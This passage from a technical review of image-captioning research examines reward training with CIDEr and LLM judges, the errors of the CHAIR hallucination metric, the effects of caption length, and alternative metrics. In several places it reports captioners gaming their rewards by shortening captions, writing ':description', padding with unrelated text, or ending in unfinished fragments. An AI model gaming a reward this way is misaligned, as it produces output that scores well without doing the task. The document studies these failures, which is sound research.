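| Precision and language | 51.8 | 152 |

Without the precision score, the captions became longer than the original model's but slightly worse on the combined measure. Ye and colleagues attribute this to less accurate captions, although the combined measure doesn't distinguish false statements from omissions. Removing the recall score barely changed the combined measure.

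A model can also exploit the reward by shortening its captions. When Ye and colleagues did not limit caption length, the average fell to 81, probably because shorter captions contain fewer errors. They solved this by giving no language score to captions less than half or more than twice as long as the reference.

A judge's biases can have stronger effects. Xing and colleagues trained one captioner with a judge biased toward short captions, and the captioner ended up writing only ":description". Another captioner, trained with a judge biased toward long captions, padded its captions with passages unrelated to the image.

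### What has replaced CIDEr and SPICE

None of these recent captioners used CIDEr or SPICE as a reward, although the 2025 video captioners mentioned earlier did use CIDEr. *ClaimDiff-RL* argues that such metrics suit detailed captions poorly, because good descriptions can differ in wording, order, length and level of detail. Xing and colleagues make a similar objection to using BLEU and ROUGE as rewards.

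CIDEr-D's length penalty is especially unsuitable for long captions because it penalises a given difference in word count equally for long and short captions. A 150-word description scored against a 170-word reference keeps only 0.4% of its score, even if the two agree on everything.

Many of the newer rewards still use reference captions or lists made in advance, but they compare content instead of phrases. *VCap* (2026) scores a caption using both the image and a reference caption. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (October 2026) trains Qwen3-VL-4B with a reward that includes points for covering the items on a checklist, as judged by a language model. Such a reward can still encourage guessing unless it penalises false statements.

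Some other rewards don't need reference captions. *Re3Cap* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests its method with two of these: CLIP's similarity score, and the similarity between the original image and the images found by searching with the caption. It also tests the method with SC-Captioner's reward for self-correction.

Overlap metrics are still used for evaluation. Jia and colleagues used BLEU-4 to score the best of many captions sampled for each image. A captioner trained with the image-search reward did well when it wrote a single caption, but with many attempts its best caption scored below that of the model without this training. The training seems to have made good captions more likely while reducing the variety of captions the model could produce.

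## What the CHAIR score misses and how comparisons can mislead

Most of the evidence about CIDEr training comes from CHAIR, which checks captions by matching their words against lists of objects. It can wrongly flag an object that is in the picture or fail to flag one that is not. Errors that equally affect the versions of a captioner trained with and without CIDEr cannot create a difference between them. But CIDEr training changes a captioner's wording, so errors that depend on wording could make one version look worse than the other.

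### How the word matching goes wrong

CHAIR relies on a fixed list of synonyms for COCO's 80 categories, which can fail in the ways the table shows. The guitar, child and goose examples come from Ben-Kish and colleagues. The problems with "orange" and hedged phrases come from *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024), and the dog bowl is hypothetical.

| Wording and picture | What CHAIR counts | Error |
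|---|---|---|
| "guitar", with no guitar in the picture | nothing | miss |
| "man", for a child | a supported person | miss |
| "duck", for a goose | a supported bird | miss |
| "an orange shirt", with no fruit in the picture | an unsupported orange | false alarm |
| "a dog bowl", with no dog in the picture | an unsupported dog | false alarm |
| "possibly a frisbee", for some other toy | an unsupported frisbee | arguably a false alarm |
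| "table", for a side table that no annotator mentioned | an unsupported dining table | false alarm |

CHAIR checks only 80 categories of object, which leave out many everyday things, including shoes. In one BLIP-2 caption, scissors were the only object it checked. CHAIR handles "hot dog" correctly, but when it has no rule for a compound, it looks up each word separately.

CHAIR parses the reference captions in the same way, so a parsing error can also make it miss a false object. If an annotator wrote "orange shirt", a caption that wrongly mentions an orange may count as correct. CHAIR also counts an object as present if even one annotator names it by mistake, and a captioner trained on similar captions may repeat the mistake.

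Rohrbach and colleagues found that using only the labels or only the reference captions gives higher rates. This is partly because removing a source can only shorten the list of supported objects, but they also judged the higher rates to be wrong.

CHAIR still counts a real object as hallucinated if both the COCO labels and the reference captions miss it. This should be rare for most categories because COCO's labels are nearly complete, but people use "table" for much more than the "dining table" label covers. In the 2018 paper, dining tables were the most common hallucination CHAIR counted for nearly every captioner, so some of those tables may have been real.

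### How much the errors matter

Ben-Kish and colleagues checked more than 400 of CHAIR's decisions about objects by hand, and did the same for their own benchmark, OpenCHAIR. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of absent objects that the metric correctly flagged and the share of present objects that it correctly accepted. Guessing at random would score 0.5.

| Captioner | CHAIR | OpenCHAIR |
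|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 0.844 | 0.945 |
| BLIP Large | 0.774 | 0.944 |
| GIT Base | 0.899 | 0.943 |
| OFA Large | 0.810 | 0.930 |

These figures give an idea of how much CHAIR could distort a comparison. Let $t$ be the true share of named objects that are absent, $s$ the share of absent objects that CHAIR flags, and $f$ the share of present objects that it flags by mistake. The measured CHAIRi is then

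$$m = st + f(1-t).$$

If $s$ and $f$ stay the same after training, and $B$ is the balanced accuracy, the measured change is

$$\Delta m = (s-f)\,\Delta t = (2B-1)\,\Delta t.$$

With the accuracies in the table, a true rise of two percentage points would appear as a rise of 1.1 to 1.6 points. Constant errors therefore make the effect of training look smaller than it is, but they cannot reverse it.

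A change in CHAIR's error rate is more of a problem. If the share of real objects that CHAIR flags by mistake rose from 2% to 4%, CHAIRi would rise by almost two points even if the captions were equally accurate. That is more than the one-point rise for TopDown-BB in the 2018 comparison.

The accuracies in the table vary between captioners, but the variation could easily be chance. CHAIR counts only about 2% to 3% of the objects these captioners name as unsupported, so a random sample of 400 named objects would contain only about ten unsupported ones.

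### Could CIDEr training change the errors?

Training on CIDEr can raise the CHAIR score by changing the words a captioner uses for the same objects. It favours common words, and COCO's 80 categories are common objects. Suppose a captioner called some pieces of furniture a "counter", which is outside those categories, before the training and a "table" afterwards. If this affects 3% of its captions, and in a third of those neither the labels nor the references support a table, CHAIRs rises by one percentage point even though the captions still refer to the same furniture.

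The opposite could also happen. Training on CIDEr teaches a captioner the names that annotators usually give to things, and CHAIR counts any name in a reference caption as correct. CHAIR may therefore wrongly flag fewer real objects when the captioner was trained on CIDEr.

A change of wording probably does not explain the largest rise in 2018. By the earlier estimate, TopDown added 17 objects per 100 captions, about five of them unsupported. Wording alone could explain this only if nearly a third of the added objects were false alarms, which is unlikely unless most of them were tables. Publishing the unsupported objects by category for each version would settle the question.

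Some evidence also comes from measures that do not use COCO's word list. VinVL's large rise on out-of-domain images was measured with a list of 139 Open Images categories. The video experiments used an entailment model instead of a list of objects, and the share of captions that no reference entails rose after training on CIDEr.

### Longer captions and fuller captions

Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious correlation between a captioner's average caption length and its hallucination rate. But their captioners all produced short captions, about nine words on average, so an effect of length would have been very hard to detect.

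Nguyen and colleagues tested a much wider range of lengths by asking two large vision-language models, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl, for short and long captions of COCO images.

| Prompt | InstructBLIP CHAIRs | InstructBLIP CHAIRi | mPLUG-Owl CHAIRs | mPLUG-Owl CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short caption | 3.1 | 2.4 | 60.6 | 22.8 |
| Textual summary | 6.5 | 5.0 | 61.3 | 23.0 |
| Detailed description | 60.9 | 27.0 | 71.4 | 26.0 |
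| Detailed textual summary | 59.1 | 25.8 | 66.3 | 24.3 |

Asking InstructBLIP for a detailed description instead of a short caption raised its CHAIRs almost twentyfold, a far larger change than any from CIDEr training.

Some increase is inevitable when a caption names more objects. If each of $n$ objects independently has a probability $e$ of being unsupported, the caption contains at least one unsupported object with probability

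$$1-(1-e)^n.$$

CHAIRs is the share of captions that name at least one object that is not in the picture, so it tends to rise when captions name more objects. If each mention has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a caption that names two objects has a 19% chance of containing an error, and one that names eight has a 57% chance. Going from two objects per caption to eight would therefore triple CHAIRs without changing the accuracy of each mention.

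InstructBLIP also became less accurate per object when it wrote longer captions. If its error rate had stayed the same as in its short captions, a description would have had to name about 38 objects to reach a CHAIRs of 60.9, far more than are labelled in a typical COCO photograph. Its CHAIRi rose elevenfold, perhaps because a detailed description has to go beyond the obvious objects. Reporting CHAIRi instead of CHAIRs therefore does not remove the effect of length.

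Prompting for a short caption may not reliably control length. mPLUG-Owl's CHAIRs was above 60 even when the prompt asked for a short caption, possibly because the model wrote a long one anyway. We cannot confirm this because the published table does not give caption lengths. Comparisons should report the actual lengths.

Many papers try to control for length by limiting the number of tokens. *OPERA* (2023) reports CHAIR with limits of 64 and 512 tokens because length can greatly affect the score, and *VIGOR* (2026) uses the same two limits. But two models with the same limit can still name different numbers of objects. *VIGOR* also reports coverage on a separate benchmark, AMBER.

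CHAIR results can be very hard to interpret when a paper doesn't report coverage. *Global Context or Local Detail?* (2026) modified LLaVA-1.5 by adding a step that checks a caption's claims. CHAIRs fell from 53.0 to 15.0, but CHAIRi fell only from 18.4 to 15.8. By the formula above, this would happen if the captions went from naming nearly four labelled objects each to about one. The method may have removed false objects, real ones or both, and we can't tell which from the CHAIR scores alone.

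*Attention Reallocation* (2025) compares methods more fairly. It adjusts its own method to match the best competitor's F1 score and then compares CHAIR. It also matches CHAIR and compares F1. Because F1 combines precision with coverage, a method cannot score better just by naming fewer objects.

Comparing cross-entropy with reward training needs the same care, because the training method can change caption length. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) finds that supervised training on short captions makes a model end its captions too early, and uses training on whole captions to reduce this bias.

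### Alternatives to CHAIR

OpenCHAIR replaces both the word list and the photographs. To build it, Ben-Kish and colleagues had the language model Llama 2 write captions mentioning many unusual objects, such as a corkscrew or a pine cone. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, then produced a picture for each caption. The team checked the pairs by hand and removed about 3%, leaving about 5,000.

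To score a captioner, a program extracts the concrete objects named in the captioner's output. A language model then judges whether an image matching the caption used to generate the picture would contain each object. This avoids a fixed list of synonyms, so "chihuahua" can match "dog" without "duck" matching "goose".

The high accuracies in the earlier table support this approach, but the language model does not process the image. If the generator added a chair that its caption did not mention, a captioner that correctly names the chair is wrongly counted as hallucinating it. Captioners may also make different errors on generated images than on real photographs.

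Researchers still use OpenCHAIR, sometimes with changes. *AdaIAT* (2026) uses 2,000 of its images and a language model that can label an object "uncertain". The hallucination rate excludes these objects, which could hide a difference between two captioners if one names more objects that are hard to judge.

Petryk and colleagues' metric, ALOHa, still uses the photographs and reference captions, but it finds the objects in the text with a language model. It adds the output of an object detector to the objects in the references, then pairs the caption's objects with the most similar ones on that list. Each object gets a score between 0 and 1, so calling a dog a "wolf" lowers the score less than calling it a "potato". The caption's score is the lowest of its object scores. If a caption mentions "a fork or knife", only one of the two has to be present.

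Petryk and colleagues tested ALOHa on three sets of captions. HAT contains 490 COCO captions in which experts marked the errors, and 400 of these captions were reserved for the final test. The other two sets, FOIL and nocaps-FOIL, contain captions with a swapped noun, taken from COCO and NoCaps respectively. The table shows how often each metric found a wrong object in captions that had an error.

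| Test | CHAIR | ALOHa |
|---|---|---|
| HAT | 6.7% | 20.3% |
| FOIL | 79.0% | 40.0% |
| nocaps-FOIL | 14.4% | 45.2% |

CHAIR did better on FOIL because the swapped words are COCO categories, which are what its list covers. The same list kept it from finding most of the errors on NoCaps.

HAT is the most relevant test because its errors were not inserted deliberately. About a third of its 400 captions, or roughly 135, seem to contain an error, so CHAIR identified an error in roughly nine of them and ALOHa in roughly 27. Both results are low partly because HAT includes wrong actions and relations, which neither metric is designed to find. Even so, CHAIR evidently detects only a small part of the errors in captions.

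ALOHa also has weaknesses. It gave a high score to "electric guitar" when the reference mentioned an acoustic one. It needs good reference captions, and its results can vary with the language model it uses.

*OVFact* (Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues, 2025) presents a measure for long captions that needs no human annotations. It uses other vision tools to look for the caption's objects in the image. Wysoczańska and colleagues report that it agrees with human judgments better than earlier measures did. This avoids the problem of incomplete references, but the measure's accuracy depends on the tools, which may miss objects or find ones that are not there.

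Human raters can judge a caption without a list of objects. *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* provides THumB, a set of human ratings of caption precision and recall on a scale from 1 to 5. According to *Vision Language Model-based Caption Evaluation Method Leveraging Visual Context Extraction* (2024), THumB covers 500 COCO images, each with one human caption and four generated ones.

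In one example, two machine captions were precise but did not mention a rainbow in the picture, an omission CHAIR could not have detected. Automatic scores placed human captions only about 250th on the COCO leaderboard, although raters preferred them to machine captions.

### Unfinished sentences that raise CIDEr

CIDEr scores can also mislead in a comparison. Rennie and colleagues found that self-critical training can produce sentence fragments unless the reward counts the end-of-sentence marker. *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning* (2017) reports similar fragments, such as "a woman is talking to a", which counting the marker largely eliminated.

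The fragments appear because phrases such as "with a" and "in front of" occur in many reference captions, so adding one can match part of a reference even when the captioner has no good noun to follow it. If the reward counts the end-of-sentence marker, a caption that ends in "with a" also contains "a" followed by that marker. Proper captions do not end that way, so the fragment loses its advantage.

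Many researchers overlooked the end-of-sequence marker. Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023), in *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token*, examined 25 captioning projects. They could find the code for only 20, of which 12 counted the marker and 8 left it out.

To measure the effect, they trained a transformer captioner with and without the marker in the reward, using four random starting points. For each starting point, both versions continued from the same model trained with cross-entropy. The table shows the average CIDEr-D on the Karpathy test split.

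| Reward | CIDEr-D | Captions that end in a fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Marker counted | 128.9 | not reported |
| Marker left out | 130.9 | 49.6% |
| Marker left out, fragments removed before scoring | 127.3 | none |

Leaving out the end-of-sequence marker raised the score by two points but left half the captions with unfinished phrases, nine in ten of which ended in "a". When Hu and colleagues removed these fragments, the score fell below that of the correct version, so the gain came entirely from the unfinished phrases.

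The gain was larger for AoA, the captioner that Biten and colleagues later gave object labels. Leaving out the marker raised AoA's score by 3.4 points on the test images and 4.1 on the validation images. By comparison, the best published score rose by only about two points between 2019 and 2020.

This mistake could also affect CHAIR. A caption that ends in "on a" omits an object that might have been wrong, so a faulty reward could raise CIDEr while reducing the number of unsupported objects. Hu and colleagues did not measure CHAIR, so this is untested.

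Most of the code behind the earlier comparisons appears to be sound. The projects that count the marker include the original region-based TopDown, AoA, OFA and the code by Luo that the 2018 comparison used for four captioners. However, Hu and colleagues checked a version of Luo's code from a 2020 paper, and the 2018 version may have differed. They could not find the code for CIIC, one of the captioners whose CHAIRs clearly rose.

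### What a clean comparison would need

A clean comparison would take three copies of a single cross-entropy model and train them further for the same number of passes through the data, one with cross-entropy, one on CIDEr and one on SPICE. This would separate the effect of the reward from that of extra training. Repeating everything from several starting points, as Hu and colleagues did, would show how much CHAIR varies by chance. The reward should count the end-of-sentence marker, and all copies should use the same decoding rule.

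The results should include both CHAIR scores, coverage, caption length and the number of objects named. If one version names more objects, the researchers could adjust how readily the other names them until their coverage matches, then compare the share of named objects that are unsupported. One way to make the adjustment is to reject candidate captions that name doubtful objects and vary how much doubt is acceptable.

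People should also check a sample of captions from each version of the captioner without knowing how that version was trained. They should check the objects CHAIR accepts as well as those it flags, because a sample of only flagged objects would leave out any invented objects that CHAIR missed. They should also judge objects outside CHAIR's 80 categories.

The sample has to be large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

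$$n = \frac{7.84\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

captions. A rise as large as TopDown's, from 8.4% to 13.6%, would need about 560 captions per version. A rise from 10% to 12% would need about 3,800, far more than the 500 images in THumB.

Using the same photographs for all versions would reduce these numbers. The raters could also skip any photograph whose captions name exactly the same objects, since every caption would get the same verdict.

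The test should also include photographs of unfamiliar objects, because VinVL's captions changed little on COCO but became much less accurate on out-of-domain images. Scoring captions for these photographs would require an open-vocabulary metric or human raters.
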